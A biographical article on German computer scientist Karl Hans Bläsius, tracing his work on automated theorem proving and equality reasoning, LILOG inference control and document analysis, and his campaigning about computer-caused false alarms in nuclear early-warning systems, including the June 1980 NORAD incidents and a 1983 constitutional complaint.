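# Karl Hans Bläsius: from automated deduction to the risk of accidental nuclear war

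## Studies and research on automated deduction, 1981–1988

Karl Hans Bläsius (born 1952) is a German computer scientist who taught at Trier University of Applied Sciences from 1990 to 2017. He is best known for warning that a computer error could set off a nuclear war. He runs the website "Atomkrieg aus Versehen" (nuclear war by accident), and in February 2026 he published the book *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg* (Artificial Intelligence and War). An early-warning system consists of the sensors, computers and staff meant to detect a nuclear missile attack before impact. Launch on warning is a policy of firing one's own missiles after such a system reports an attack but before the incoming missiles hit. Accidental nuclear war is nuclear war that starts from a false alarm, a fault or a misjudgement, without a prior decision to attack.

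Bläsius began his research with computer programs that prove theorems. He studied mathematics, physics and computer science at RWTH Aachen University, according to *Prof. Dr. Karl Hans Bläsius*, a short biography from the Bavarian research institute bidt that gives no dates for his studies. Marischka (2026), in *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null*, a review of the book, dates his work on artificial intelligence from 1981, first in Karlsruhe and later in Kaiserslautern with Jörg Siekmann. The two had already written a project proposal together at Karlsruhe in 1979 on handling equality in automatic proofs. Bläsius kept working on that subject until his doctorate, which he took at Kaiserslautern under Siekmann in 1986. From 1983 he also worked on early-warning systems, again with Siekmann as co-author.

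### Resolution and the trouble with equality

Automated deduction is the branch of AI that builds programs to derive logical consequences from given statements. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", no program can decide for every statement whether it follows from given axioms. Baader, Beckert and Nipkow explain in *Deduktion*, a survey of the field, that a prover can confirm in finite time any statement that does follow, but may run forever on the others. They add that the early provers proved only very trivial theorems without human help.

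Most theorem provers at the time worked with clauses. A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a simple statement such as P(a), meaning "a has the property P", or its negation, ¬P(a). The letters a and b stand for particular objects, and x and y stand for any object. To prove a claim, the program adds the claim's negation to the axioms and looks for a contradiction. This method, called proof by refutation, succeeds when the program derives the empty clause, which has no literals and so cannot be true.

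The rule that does the deriving is resolution, which John Alan Robinson published in 1965. It takes two clauses that contain opposite literals and finds the most general substitution for the variables that makes those literals match. Then it drops the matched pair and joins what remains into a new clause. Suppose the claim is Q(b), so that its negation appears as the third clause here:

1. P(a)
2. ¬P(x) or Q(x)
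3. ¬Q(b)
4. a = b

Setting x to a lets clauses 1 and 2 cancel on P, which leaves Q(a). The proof stops there because a and b are different constants, so Q(a) cannot cancel against ¬Q(b). Starting from ¬Q(b) instead yields ¬P(b), which cannot cancel against P(a) for the same reason. The equation in clause 4 would remove the mismatch, but resolution treats "=" as a predicate symbol with no special meaning, and no clause contains a negated equation for it to cancel.

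One remedy is to spell out the meaning of "=" in further clauses. These state that everything equals itself, that equations work in both directions, that equations chain together, and that equals may replace equals in every argument place of every predicate and function. For Q, the replacement axiom is ¬(x = y) or ¬Q(x) or Q(y). Resolving it with clause 4 and then with Q(a) gives Q(b), which contradicts clause 3. A proof now exists, but the program has to find it among all the other inferences the axioms permit. Even this toy problem of four clauses needs five axioms. The chaining axiom resolves with itself to give a statement about three equations in a row, then four, and so on without end, and each result is a candidate for resolution with every clause already derived.

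Paramodulation builds these axioms into a second rule of inference. *Paramodulation and Theorem-Proving in First-Order Theories with Equality* (Robinson and Wos 1983) is a reprint of the 1969 paper that introduced the rule (this Robinson is not the inventor of resolution). The program matches one side of an equation with a term inside a clause and puts the other side in its place. From Q(a) and a = b, it gets Q(b) in one step. The only axiom still needed is x = x.

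Paramodulation shortens proofs, but the rule applies almost everywhere. A standard test problem asks for a proof that a group is commutative if every element multiplied by itself gives the identity e. The proof takes one line on paper. Since xyxy = e, multiplying by x on the left and y on the right gives yx = xy. The logician Alan Bundy estimated that a program trying every possible paramodulation step level by level would have to search 12<sup>10</sup> steps, about 62 billion. *Construction of Equality Graphs* (Bläsius, 1986) opens with this estimate.

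### The Markgraf Karl prover

The Karlsruhe group wanted a prover that made better choices and so needed less searching. *The Markgraf Karl Refutation Procedure* (1981) presented it at IJCAI, the main international AI conference. The paper had six authors, Bläsius, Norbert Eisinger, Siekmann, Gert Smolka, Alexander Herold and Christoph Walther, and does not separate their contributions. The Karl of the title is the margrave who founded Karlsruhe. The German Research Foundation had paid for the project since 1976, and the program had taken about ten person-years by 1981. As a final test, the group planned to have it prove a whole textbook of automata theory.

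The program was built around the clause graph, an idea of the logician Robert Kowalski. Each node is a literal, and the literals of a clause are grouped together. A link joins two literals if they have opposite signs and some substitution makes them match, and the link records that substitution. Each link therefore represents one possible resolution step, and the program chooses its next step by choosing a link. After the step, it removes the link and adds the new clause, which inherits those of its parents' links that still fit. This way the program never has to compare the new clause with the entire collection.

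The program relies heavily on deletion. A literal without links can never be resolved away, so its clause is useless for the proof. The program deletes the clause together with the links on its other literals, which may leave literals in further clauses without links. The four clauses above show how effective this is and where it fails. Their graph has two links, from P(a) to ¬P(x) and from Q(x) to ¬Q(b). The equation a = b has none, so the program deletes it immediately. One resolution step then produces the clause Q(a), which has no links either, and the deletions continue until the graph is empty. An empty graph means that the clauses contain no contradiction, which is correct if "=" is an arbitrary symbol but wrong if it means equality.

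Bläsius and colleagues tried about twenty measures of how promising a link was. In the version they settled on, the program first takes any step that shrinks the graph. It then scores the remaining links by a weighted combination of measures and normally chooses the highest. At intervals, a separate routine searches several steps ahead for a quick finish. The initial graph had almost 10,000 links for a notoriously difficult formula that the logician Peter Andrews had set as a challenge in 1979, but splitting and deletion kept the working graph to 50 or fewer.

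The group compared its prover with eight procedures that researchers at the University of Maryland had tested. On one problem, the best of the eight generated 335 clauses and the worst 1,521, while the Karlsruhe program generated 9. These counts leave out the time and memory needed to choose which clauses to generate. The group acknowledged that it had no evidence that a traditional prover, which quickly generated tens of thousands of clauses, was any less capable, and drew a comparison with chess, where brute-force programs were beating cleverer ones.

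They also acknowledged that a rival American system could prove harder theorems than theirs, mainly because it handled equality well. The Karlsruhe tests had still used the plain equality axioms.

### Equality graphs

Bläsius worked on this gap. Siekmann and Graham Wrightson had already added a second kind of link to the clause graph, running from one side of an equation to any term it could replace. Test problems often contained more than 10,000 of these links, which was far too many, and a single link gave little indication of whether its step was useful. In "Equality-Reasoning in Clause Graphs" (IJCAI 1983), Bläsius proposed looking for combinations of links that would together make two literals cancel.

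His 1986 report explains how this was supposed to work and why it did not. The program tested each combination against conditions that are quick to check and that any valid combination must meet. For example, all the substitutions must agree, so the program could reject a combination that sets x to a in one place and to b in another, along with every larger combination containing it. David Waltz had used constraints of this kind with great success to interpret line drawings of solid objects, where a wrong combination of readings can usually be detected once two, three or four elements are combined. Bläsius found the reverse with equations and called it the "Anti Waltz Effect". Axioms are full of variables, which match nearly anything, so an invalid combination of n steps would typically pass the tests until all but the last one, two or three steps were in place. By his own account, the method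 improved on earlier ones but was still inadequate.

He then turned the procedure round. Instead of generating combinations and weeding out the bad ones, the program starts from the two terms it has to make equal and builds a graph that closes the differences between them, outermost symbol first. A shortened version of the example in his report shows the steps. The task is to show that g(a) equals f(c), given these equations:

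- g(x) = h(x, b)
- h(y, z) = h(z, y)
- h(b, a) = f(b)
- b = c

The outer symbols g and f differ. The first and third equations, laid end to end, lead from a g to an f, so the program inserts both into the graph. Three gaps remain. Between g(a) and g(x) it is enough to set x to a. Between f(b) and f(c) the equation b = c does the job. The middle gap, between h(x, b) and h(b, a), is harder. The outer symbols agree, but comparing the arguments in order would require b to equal a, and no equation gives that. So the program goes back up one level and looks for an equation between the two h-terms as wholes. The second equation swaps the arguments of h, and it fits if x is a, which agrees with the first gap. The finished graph contains the proof:

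g(a) = h(a, b) = h(b, a) = f(b) = f(c)

Before the program closes the middle gap, the unfinished graph is already a proof of an easier problem, one that ignores some of the arguments of h. Bläsius treated such graphs as plans for the real proof. They also make mistakes easier to correct. In ordinary paramodulation, one bad early step can make all the good steps after it useless, and the program has to go back and find them again. In an equality graph, it can replace the part that causes a conflict and keep the rest. It can also store several solutions to one gap side by side, so that it constructs each of them at most once.

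The report dates from April 1986, when the method existed as a separate program. Its control component was preliminary and picked the next gap "rather arbitrarily". Bläsius nevertheless reported that the program solved the standard test problems easily and that its integration into the Markgraf Karl prover was under way. In *Equality Reasoning Based on Graphs*, the printed version of his doctoral thesis, Bläsius (1987) gave the method a formal basis, with results on soundness (it proves only equalities that follow) and completeness (it can prove any that do).

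The last paper of this line in the period, "Partial Unification for Graph Based Equational Reasoning", written with Siekmann, appeared at the deduction conference CADE in 1988. It compares the graph method with two earlier ones, E-resolution and RUE-resolution. Ohlbach and Siekmann explain the difference between these two in *The Markgraf Karl Refutation Procedure* (1989), a retrospective on the whole project. E-resolution lets two literals cancel only after a series of replacements has made them match completely. Finding that series is hard, and because no general test can determine whether it exists, there is no general way to decide when the program should stop searching. RUE-resolution lets the literals cancel at once and records the mismatch as an inequality to be refuted later. With Q(a) and ¬Q(b), it would produce the clause "a does not equal b", which a = b then refutes. But any two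 opposite literals with the same predicate can now cancel, and the difficulty shifts to the part of the program that must refute the resulting inequalities. Bläsius proposed the equality graph for that part.

In 1989, Ohlbach and Siekmann assessed the method less favourably than the reports of 1986 and 1987 had. The program was still a prototype outside the main prover and handled only equations without conditions. On the usual examples from group and ring theory, they judged completion procedures superior. These procedures give each equation a direction, so that the program always rewrites towards the simpler side. Bläsius's method used the structure of the two terms to be made equal but largely ignored the structure of the equations, which was more useful for reducing the search on these problems. Ohlbach and Siekmann had not yet been able to try significant examples from other fields,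 so they thought a final assessment premature, and they hoped to combine the approaches. They had no such doubts about the older replacement links, the basis of the 1983 attempt, which they called "a blind alley".

Completion prevailed as the method for handling equality in the Markgraf Karl prover itself. In *Solving Equality Reasoning Problems with a Connection Graph Theorem Prover*, Präcklein (1990) built a completion procedure into the prover and reported satisfactory results. The wider field moved in a similar direction. Vampire, which won the main category of the 2009 world championship for provers, handled equality by superposition, a form of paramodulation that also uses a term ordering to limit replacements.

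Bläsius and Hans-Jürgen Bürckert, a colleague on the project, also published *Deduction Systems in Artificial Intelligence* (1989), which Ohlbach and Siekmann count among the standard textbooks. By 1988 Bläsius was publishing on the inference engine of LILOG, a language-understanding project at IBM.

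## First work on nuclear early-warning computers, 1983–1987

Bläsius took up early-warning systems and accidental nuclear war in 1983, during his third year of research on theorem provers. The date comes from the author note in *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* (Bläsius and Siekmann, 2021), an article on AI in military early warning. That note, bidt's biography and Marischka's review do not explain what prompted him.

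Bläsius may have come to the subject through Siekmann, who received a chair in computer science and AI at Kaiserslautern in 1983. In the same year, Siekmann and four other professors went to court over West Germany's part in a NATO early-warning system. Bläsius was working with him on equality reasoning at the time, but the connection is a guess from the dates. Books on the subject were also available. Daniel Frei, a political scientist in Zurich, published *Der ungewollte Atomkrieg* (The Unintended Nuclear War) in 1983. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983, now the most famous of all, cannot have contributed, because it stayed secret for years.

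### Pershing II and the warning time

In 1979 NATO decided to station new American medium-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe if talks with the Soviet Union failed. West Germany was to receive cruise missiles and the Pershing II, a fast ballistic missile. Millions of West Germans protested with petitions, blockades and human chains, as Streibl (2009) recounts in *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V.*, a history of the computer scientists' peace organisation. The protests peaked in the autumn of 1983, and the West German parliament approved the stationing that November.

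Part of the objection was to the Pershing II's short flight time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. In a submission to the Federal Constitutional Court, the Greens put the Pershing II's flight time to the Moscow area at about 12 to 14 minutes.

Nuclear deterrence normally allows a government to wait. Bläsius and Siekmann explain that a country able to absorb an attack and still strike back can let the first missiles land before it decides anything. A false alarm then does little harm, because no missiles land. Launch on warning becomes attractive once a government fears that a first strike would destroy its missiles, or the leaders and communication lines it needs to fire them. Within the flight time of the incoming missiles, sensors must then detect and track them, staff must judge whether the attack is real, someone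 must reach the head of government, and the launch crews must receive the order and fire. The equipment determines how long detection and transmission take, so a shorter flight time leaves less time for human judgement. The obvious way to save some of that time is to let computers do more of the assessment.

The Green members of parliament made this argument in a bill of 24 October 1983 for a consultative referendum on the missiles, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung einer konsultativen Volksbefragung* (Bard, Bastian and colleagues, 1983). They wrote that cutting the warning time to a few minutes would come with a switch to launch on warning, and that a computer error would then be more likely to start a nuclear war "aus Versehen" (by accident). Bläsius later used the same phrase in his website's name. The bill also reprinted a petition from a meeting of about 450 judges and public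 prosecutors, who feared that the new missiles would greatly increase the danger of a nuclear war caused by a technical breakdown.

Bard and colleagues described launch on warning as "automatic counterstrike", which goes too far, because the policy can leave the decision with a person. But a person with only a few minutes has little to go on except what the computers display. The Pershing II shortened Moscow's warning time, so Soviet computers were the most directly affected. West Germans had to worry about faults in a system they knew almost nothing about.

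### The false alarms of June 1980

Much more was known about American faults. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs two of them from declassified documents and a report to the US Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater.

NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, received the data from all American warning satellites and radars. It passed its assessment to the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers. The lines to these centres carried a message all the time so that staff could see that the circuits worked. The message included the number of incoming missiles. In the early summer of 1980, a faulty 47-cent computer chip began to insert the digit 2 into that number at random.

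The displays first went wrong on 28 May, for about six seconds. Nobody raised an alarm, though NORAD began a technical investigation. On 3 June the errors lasted longer. The accounts differ on some details, but the sequence was roughly this (US East Coast time):

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 02:25 | The Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200 |
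| 02:27 | The Strategic Air Command sends its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD states that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:31 | The Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command centres |
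| 02:49 | He raises it to the second of three levels, which brings in senior commanders |
| 02:51 | The flying command post for the Pacific takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally answers "no" |
| 02:57 | The conference ends, and the Strategic Air Command ends its own alert a minute later |

Almost all the figures consist of twos and zeros, as the fault would produce. The faulty chip does not quite explain two others, a count of 9,000 on 28 May and one of 6 on 6 June. Shortly after the conference began, a display showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already hit their targets.

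The Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could check the first reports against data they received directly from the satellites and radars used to detect submarine missiles, which showed no attack. They had no direct data on the 2,020 intercontinental missiles and depended on NORAD. Hart and Goldwater found that during the ten minutes before the duty officer raised the conference to the second level, all the command posts were convinced the data were wrong. They explained his decision as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction rejects this explanation as too generous, since he could have ended the incident much earlier.

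The error recurred three days later. NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce it, and on 6 June the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. The crews started their engines again, although by then the command knew that the system was producing false messages. The conference ended four minutes after the first false display, but the Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

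Neither alarm came close to a launch. The third-level conference, which includes the president, never met. NORAD had also given the right answer within about three minutes on 3 June, which counts in the system's favour. But the command centres needed 33 minutes to resolve an alarm that hardly anyone believed, more than twice the flight time the Greens gave for a Pershing II. Staff with less time might have cut the procedure short, but they might equally have acted on the display. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* puts more weight on the procedures than on the chip. The checklists reflected the assumption that an attack could come at any minute, and they had no entry for a display that the operator did not trust.

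### The declaration and the constitutional complaint

In the summer of 1983, German computer scientists started an initiative called "Informatiker warnen vor dem programmierten Atomkrieg" (Computer Scientists Warn of Programmed Nuclear War). *Atomkrieg aus Versehen* (Hügel, 2012) reports that several thousand computing professionals signed its declaration. Stefan Hügel wrote this short history while chairman of the organisation that grew out of the campaign.

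Five professors of computer science, physics and law then lodged a constitutional complaint, the procedure by which people in Germany can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to protect their basic rights. They were Wolfgang Däubler, Wolfgang Gebhardt, Klaus Haefner, Wilhelm Steinmüller and Siekmann. Bläsius was not one of them, and neither Hügel nor Streibl mentions him as taking part in the complaint or the declaration.

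The file number, 2 BvR 1775/83, shows that the complaint dates from 1983, a promising year for legal action over computers. Complaints had already led the Court to suspend a national census, and on 15 December it prohibited the census and established a basic right to control one's personal data.

The professors objected to West Germany's part in preparing, building and running an early-warning and decision system for nuclear war in Europe. They said NATO was already operating and extending such a system on West German soil. It was meant to respond to a Soviet first strike, for example with SS-20 missiles, in the few minutes before the missiles arrived. A fault could therefore cause the West to fire when no attack was under way, and the Warsaw Pact would then retaliate and devastate West Germany. The complainants cited errors at NORAD as evidence that such a fault was very likely. They also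 argued that neither people nor machines could tell a real attack from an apparent one in so short a time. They believed this risk violated their right to life, and the permanent threat violated their dignity and freedom.

In October 1984 they sent the Court further material:

- A parliamentary inquiry had examined the dismissal of General Günter Kießling. It found that the defence minister, Manfred Wörner, could not have known that a report on the general contained false statements, because the responsible superiors had already checked it. The professors asked whether a warning system might not mislead a minister or an American president in the same way.
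- The US Department of Defense had disclosed serious faults in circuits that Texas Instruments supplied for military use.
- President Reagan had joked during a microphone test that he had outlawed Russia and that the bombing would begin in five minutes. The professors doubted that the psychological barrier to a nuclear attack was high enough.
- By their figures, there was a false alarm at the middle level of decision almost every day.

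The comparison with Kießling was apt in one respect, since the officers in Nebraska on 3 June 1980 had no sensor data of their own to check the warning of 2,020 intercontinental missiles, much as Wörner had only a report that others had approved. The professors' figure for false alarms needs qualification. For 1979 and 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year at the lowest level, but fewer than 100 a year concerned a possible threat to North America. All of these conferences began with a real physical signal. Random computer failures like the one in June 1980 occurred two or three times a year. The professors may have had later and higher numbers, but even daily alarms would mostly have meant that the sensors were detecting harmless events and the staff were recognising them as harmless.

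In 1984 the Court ruled the complaint inadmissible, for reasons that had little to do with computers. The judges wrote that a court needs more than completely vague assumptions about the size and likelihood of a danger to decide whether it violates a basic right. Here the danger depended largely on the decisions of a foreign state and on changing political and military conditions, and there was no reliable method for assessing these in advance. The ruling left open whether the system was as unreliable as the professors said. It did expose a weakness in their case, since they could show that faults occurred but had no way to calculate how often a fault would lead to a launch.

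This case is easy to confuse with two others about the missiles themselves. In its first Pershing decision, on 16 December 1983, the Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints against the stationing. It held that such a complaint is admissible only if German authorities, not foreign ones, could be responsible for the harm. In December 1984 the Court rejected the Greens' claim that the government had needed parliament to pass a law before agreeing to the missiles.

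The campaign had meanwhile led to a lasting organisation, the Forum Informatiker für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility, FIfF), which computer scientists founded in Bonn on 2 June 1984. They modelled it on an American group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, and the computer critic Joseph Weizenbaum attended as one of that group's representatives. FIfF's magazine, FIfF-Kommunikation (2021), later gave the "threatened" use of automatic early-warning systems in Europe as a main reason for the founding, although the five professors' complaint had described a system already in operation. Many specialists had feared the combination of short warning times and large, error-ridden software.

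A team from Kaiserslautern put together the FIfF newsletter from 1984 to 1987. Siekmann and Bläsius both had ties to the university there, but Streibl does not name the members of the team.

### The article of 1987

The earliest firm evidence of Bläsius's own work on the subject dates from February 1987, when he and Siekmann published the 16-page article *Computergestützte Frühwarn- und Entscheidungssysteme* (Computer-Based Early-Warning and Decision Systems) in *Informatik-Spektrum*, the journal of the German computer science society (Bläsius and Siekmann 1987). Siekmann had used the same main title in 1984 for a report on the state of the constitutional complaint, so the article seems to have continued that work. The two men reused the title in 2023, adding "for nuclear threats", in *Wissenschaft für den Frieden*, an issue of FIfF-Kommunikation.

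Their article appeared in the same 1987 issue as a better-known one by the software engineer David Parnas, who had resigned from an advisory panel for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down incoming missiles from space. Parnas argued, as Hügel quotes him, that nobody could test the software adequately, so nobody could expect it to work properly the first time it was needed. He did not object to the plan's aim. Early-warning computers have the advantage of running every day, so faults like the one in the 47-cent chip show up in normal use. But their operators cannot rehearse a real attack either, or a false alarm during a real crisis.

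## Industry and the Trier professorship, to 2017

From 1987 Bläsius also published on two practical problems, reading paper documents and understanding German text. He worked at the electrical company AEG, at IBM and at Dortmund University of Applied Sciences before he became a professor in Trier in 1990. bidt lists the three posts in that order but gives no dates. Marischka adds only that Bläsius worked in industry before the professorship and "in between".

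His publications give some clues to the dates of his earlier posts. A 1987 paper on recognising printed characters would fit AEG, which built machines that read addresses on letters. His papers for IBM's language project begin in 1987 or 1988. But publication dates are a poor guide to employment, since an IBM report of 1992 also carries his name, two years after he moved to Trier. No similar evidence helps to date the Dortmund post, but if bidt lists his posts in chronological order, it came shortly before Trier.

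AEG and IBM both had ties to Siekmann through DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. He was one of its founders, and the two companies were among its first shareholders in 1988, according to the opening pages of Dengel's 1990 DFKI report *A Step Towards Understanding Paper Documents*.

### Reading characters with rules

Document analysis means automatically reading and sorting documents such as invoices and extracting information from them. Bläsius's first paper on it was *Regelgesteuerte Zeichenerkennung und Dokumentklassifikation* ("Rule-Guided Character Recognition and Document Classification") (Bayer and Bläsius, 1987). It is one page long and appeared in the proceedings of a German conference on pattern recognition.

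A program of this kind cleans up a scanned image, divides it into blocks, lines, words and characters, and compares the shape of each character with stored shapes. Shape alone is often ambiguous, because a zero looks like a capital O and a 5 looks like an S. The program therefore keeps several candidates for each character and uses rules about the surroundings to choose between them.

If the best guess for a word is "1O5,8S" and "DM" (Deutsche Mark) stands next to it, the program might apply a rule that an amount of money consists of digits, with a comma before the last two. It then takes the second-best candidates for the O and the S and reads 105,85. Rules can also classify the whole document. If a page contains the word "Rechnung" (invoice), a tax rate and a total, it is probably an invoice.

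The two tasks depend on each other. Once a program has identified a document as an invoice, it can look for an amount near the bottom of the page and apply the digit rule there, but it has to read some of the characters before it can identify the document. Misclassifying a document can therefore cause further reading errors. Rules make such errors easy to trace, because a person can look up which rule the program applied, but somebody has to write rules for each new kind of document.

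### LILOG and the control of inference

LILOG, short for linguistic and logical methods, was IBM Germany's attempt to build a program that could understand non-technical German texts that any adult could follow. The researchers tested the program's understanding by asking it questions about the texts. The project ran from 1985 to July 1990 with partners at six German universities. John Bateman, reviewing a 1992 book about it, counted it among the largest language-processing projects up to that time.

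Such questions usually require knowledge that the text leaves out. For example, answering "Which buildings can visitors enter in the morning?" from the sentence "The museum opens at ten" requires knowing that a museum is a building, that ten o'clock is in the morning and that visitors can enter a museum once it opens. LILOG translated texts into logical statements and kept such everyday knowledge in a knowledge base, also written in logic. The inference engine combined the two to derive the answer.

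This is automated deduction again, but the engine now has to avoid working through irrelevant information. A knowledge base about everyday life contains a great many facts and rules, almost all of them irrelevant to any one question, whereas a mathematician who gives a prover a problem from group theory supplies only a handful of axioms, most of which matter.

One way to do so is to build some of the knowledge into how the engine matches terms. In a logic with sorts, each variable has a type, such as "building" or "time of day". A variable for buildings can stand for the museum but not for ten o'clock, so the engine rejects that match before making an inference step. Bläsius and Ulrich Hedtstück worked on a related technique in "Resolution with Feature Unification", a 1987 conference paper that also appeared as a LILOG report in 1988. A feature is a named property with a value, such as an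 opening time of ten. When the engine matches two descriptions, it merges their features if they are compatible. For a museum, an opening time of ten is compatible with free entry but not with an opening time of eleven.

The LILOG work drew on the Karlsruhe research. *Structure and control of the L-LILOG Inference system* (Bläsius, Rollinger and Siekmann, 1990) cites both the paper that introduced paramodulation and a book on resolution with sorts by Christoph Walther, who had worked on the Markgraf Karl prover.

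Sorts and features rule out steps that make no sense, but many sensible but useless steps remain, and the engine still has to select which to try first. In *Reasoning About Control*, Davis asked how a programmer can ensure that a program applies its knowledge effectively. The usual answers were to choose a suitable search method or to store the knowledge so that the program could find the right piece quickly. Davis explored whether the program itself could reason about which knowledge to apply.

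To do that, the engine needs metaknowledge, which is knowledge about how to use other knowledge. An example is the advice to try rules about time before rules about architecture when a question is about opening times. Unlike ordinary knowledge such as "museums are buildings", this advice adds no facts about museums and doesn't change what follows from the text. If the advice is good, the engine finds the answer sooner.

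Bläsius wrote about how an inference engine chooses its next step in *Knowledge Based Control of the LILOG Inference Engine: Kinds of Metaknowledge* (1991). The Markgraf Karl prover had made this choice with a weighted scoring formula, which is hard to interpret and hard to adjust for a new subject. Explicit metaknowledge is easier to read and change, but consulting it takes time, which is wasted if it saves less work than it adds.

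His paper appeared in the project's final report, *Text Understanding in LILOG* (Herzog and Rollinger, 1991), whose publisher advertised LILOG as "a successful project in every respect". Three other researchers wrote the chapter on the engine as a whole, *The LILOG inference engine* (Bollinger, Lorenz and Pletat, 1991), so Bläsius was one contributor among several and specialised in control. His last LILOG publication, a 1992 report with Stefan Bayerl, proposed a "graph based extension" of the engine two years after the project had ended.

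### Document analysis in Trier

In Trier, Bläsius taught "Knowledge-Based Systems". These programs draw conclusions from explicitly written facts and rules, and they were the main form of symbolic AI. Their designers keep the knowledge separate from the inference engine so that, in principle, they can reuse the engine for a different task by giving it new rules.

His research in Trier focused on document analysis, with the practical aim of reducing the work of handling incoming paper in offices. In *Document Analysis at DFKI* (1995), Baumann, Malburg and colleagues described the goal as an electronic version of each document that records its layout, text and meaning as well as its image. Norbert Kuhn, a co-author, then worked with Bläsius in Trier and later became president of the university.

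With Kuhn, Beate Grawemeyer and Isabel John, Bläsius presented a system at the main international conference on document analysis, held in Ulm in August 1997. *Knowledge-based document analysis* (1997) starts from the observation that such systems perform well only if they can use knowledge about the field the documents come from. It distinguishes three sorts of knowledge, which an invoice can illustrate:

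- Syntactic knowledge concerns form. An invoice has a sender, a date, a list of items and a total, and the total usually stands below the items.
- Semantic knowledge concerns meaning. The items and the tax should add up to the total, so a sum that does not fit points to a reading error.
- Strategic knowledge concerns the order of work. It may be best to look for the sender first, because a known supplier's invoices always have the same layout.

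Strategic knowledge is another name for metaknowledge. Bläsius and his colleagues designed a language in which a developer could write down both the structure of the documents and the strategy for analysing them. For example, the developer describes an invoice and states which analysis steps to try first, and the system interprets both. This makes the system easier to adapt to a new kind of document than the many programs that fix the order of the steps in their code, although someone still has to write the descriptions.

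The abstract describes this design but reports no error rates. The paper had little influence on other researchers, with seven citations in the Scopus database.

In 2003 Bläsius and Andreas Arens applied the approach to web pages. Their project, INFOX-I, was meant to help people search the internet for information on a particular subject. Ordinary search engines ignored the context of a query, so users had to sort through many irrelevant results. The Trier group wanted a program that would use knowledge about the subject to select the relevant pages and extract the information from them. Web pages need no character recognition, but the program still has to identify which text is, for example, a price or a date. The 2003 paper outlined the concepts while the project was still in progress.

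It was his last research paper from Trier in dblp, a large computer science bibliography, which lists nothing more by him until a 2021 article on unintended nuclear war. Professors at German universities of applied sciences teach about twice as many hours as those at research universities, which may explain some of the gap. According to bidt, start-up companies put the results of his document projects into practice. The institute does not name the companies or say whether he founded them, advised them or only supplied the research.

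### Recall, precision and thresholds

A program that sorts documents normally scores each one on how closely it resembles, for example, an invoice. It then treats every document that scores above a threshold set by the developer as an invoice. Two measures describe how well this works. Recall is the share of real invoices that the program finds. Precision is the share of documents labelled as invoices that are invoices. According to Marischka, Bläsius explains both measures in his 2026 book as part of a general introduction to classification, in which military uses play no significant role.

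The following numbers are invented for illustration. An office receives 1,000 documents, and 100 of them are invoices.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoices found | 80 | 98 |
| Invoices missed | 20 | 2 |
| Other documents labelled as invoices | 5 | 60 |
| Recall | 80 of 100 = 80% | 98 of 100 = 98% |
| Precision | 80 of 85 = 94% | 98 of 158 = 62% |

A missed invoice ends up in the wrong pile, so the office pays late, loses a discount for prompt payment or receives a reminder with a fee. A letter mistaken for an invoice goes to the accounts department, where a clerk has to notice the error and forward the letter. If it is a complaint or the cancellation of a contract, the delay can cost more than a late payment. In the worst case, the office pays a quotation as if it were an invoice.

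The loose threshold finds 18 more invoices but produces 55 more false hits, about three for each additional invoice. It is the better choice if a missed invoice costs the office more than about three times as much as a false hit.

No threshold removes both errors, because the scores overlap. A badly scanned invoice may score lower than a neatly printed quotation. A threshold low enough to catch the invoice then also lets in the quotation, and raising it to exclude the quotation loses the invoice. Better recognition can reduce the overlap and make both errors rarer.

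Offices can solve part of the problem by using both thresholds at once. The program accepts the 85 documents above the strict threshold and rejects the 842 below the loose one. This leaves 73 documents, including 18 invoices, for a clerk to check by hand instead of all 1,000. If the clerk makes no mistakes, only 2 missed invoices and 5 false hits remain. This solution requires a person with enough time and information to judge the doubtful cases.

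Precision also depends on how common invoices are. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 documents are invoices and that the program with the loose threshold makes errors at the same rates as before. It now finds about 10 invoices and produces about 66 false hits, so precision falls from 62% to about 13%. With the same error rates, a program produces more false alarms for each real case when the thing it looks for is rarer.

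### Retirement from the professorship

Bläsius left his post on 31 August 2017, according to Hochschule Trier's report for 2017 and 2018. The report lists him among the departing professors, with the subject "Wissensbasierte Systeme" (knowledge-based systems).

Descriptions of his status since then differ. bidt calls him retired, his author page at the American news site Common Dreams calls him "professor emeritus", and Marischka wrote in June 2026 that he still teaches in Trier. These statements can all be true, since retired professors in Germany often teach individual courses and English-language publications commonly use "emeritus" for any retired professor. In its report, the university confirms only that he left the professorship, and does not call him "emeritus" or mention any later teaching.

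## Retirement and the campaign against accidental nuclear war, 2017–2026

Bläsius returned to the nuclear question in print in February 2021, three and a half years after he gave up his professorship. *Unintended nuclear war* (Bläsius and Siekmann, 2021), a three-page article in a German AI journal, discussed whether AI could make early-warning systems safer against false alarms. A month later the broadcaster SWR cited him in a television programme on whether AI could set off a nuclear war. According to *Dokumentation des SWR*, a summary on the website of the peace campaign Neue Entspannungspolitik, his view was that AI is by no means infallible. The programme added that people make mistakes too, but had so far always decided against a nuclear strike when an alarm came. That is true, but it is limited evidence of human reliability, because a decision to strike might have left nobody to record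 it.

His website atomkrieg-aus-versehen.de existed by 26 April 2021, when he signed two open letters on its behalf. The profiles of him do not give its start date, and they differ on his role. Common Dreams calls him the founder, but his own 2021 author note uses "Mitinitiator" (co-initiator), which implies that others helped to start the site. The note does not name them.

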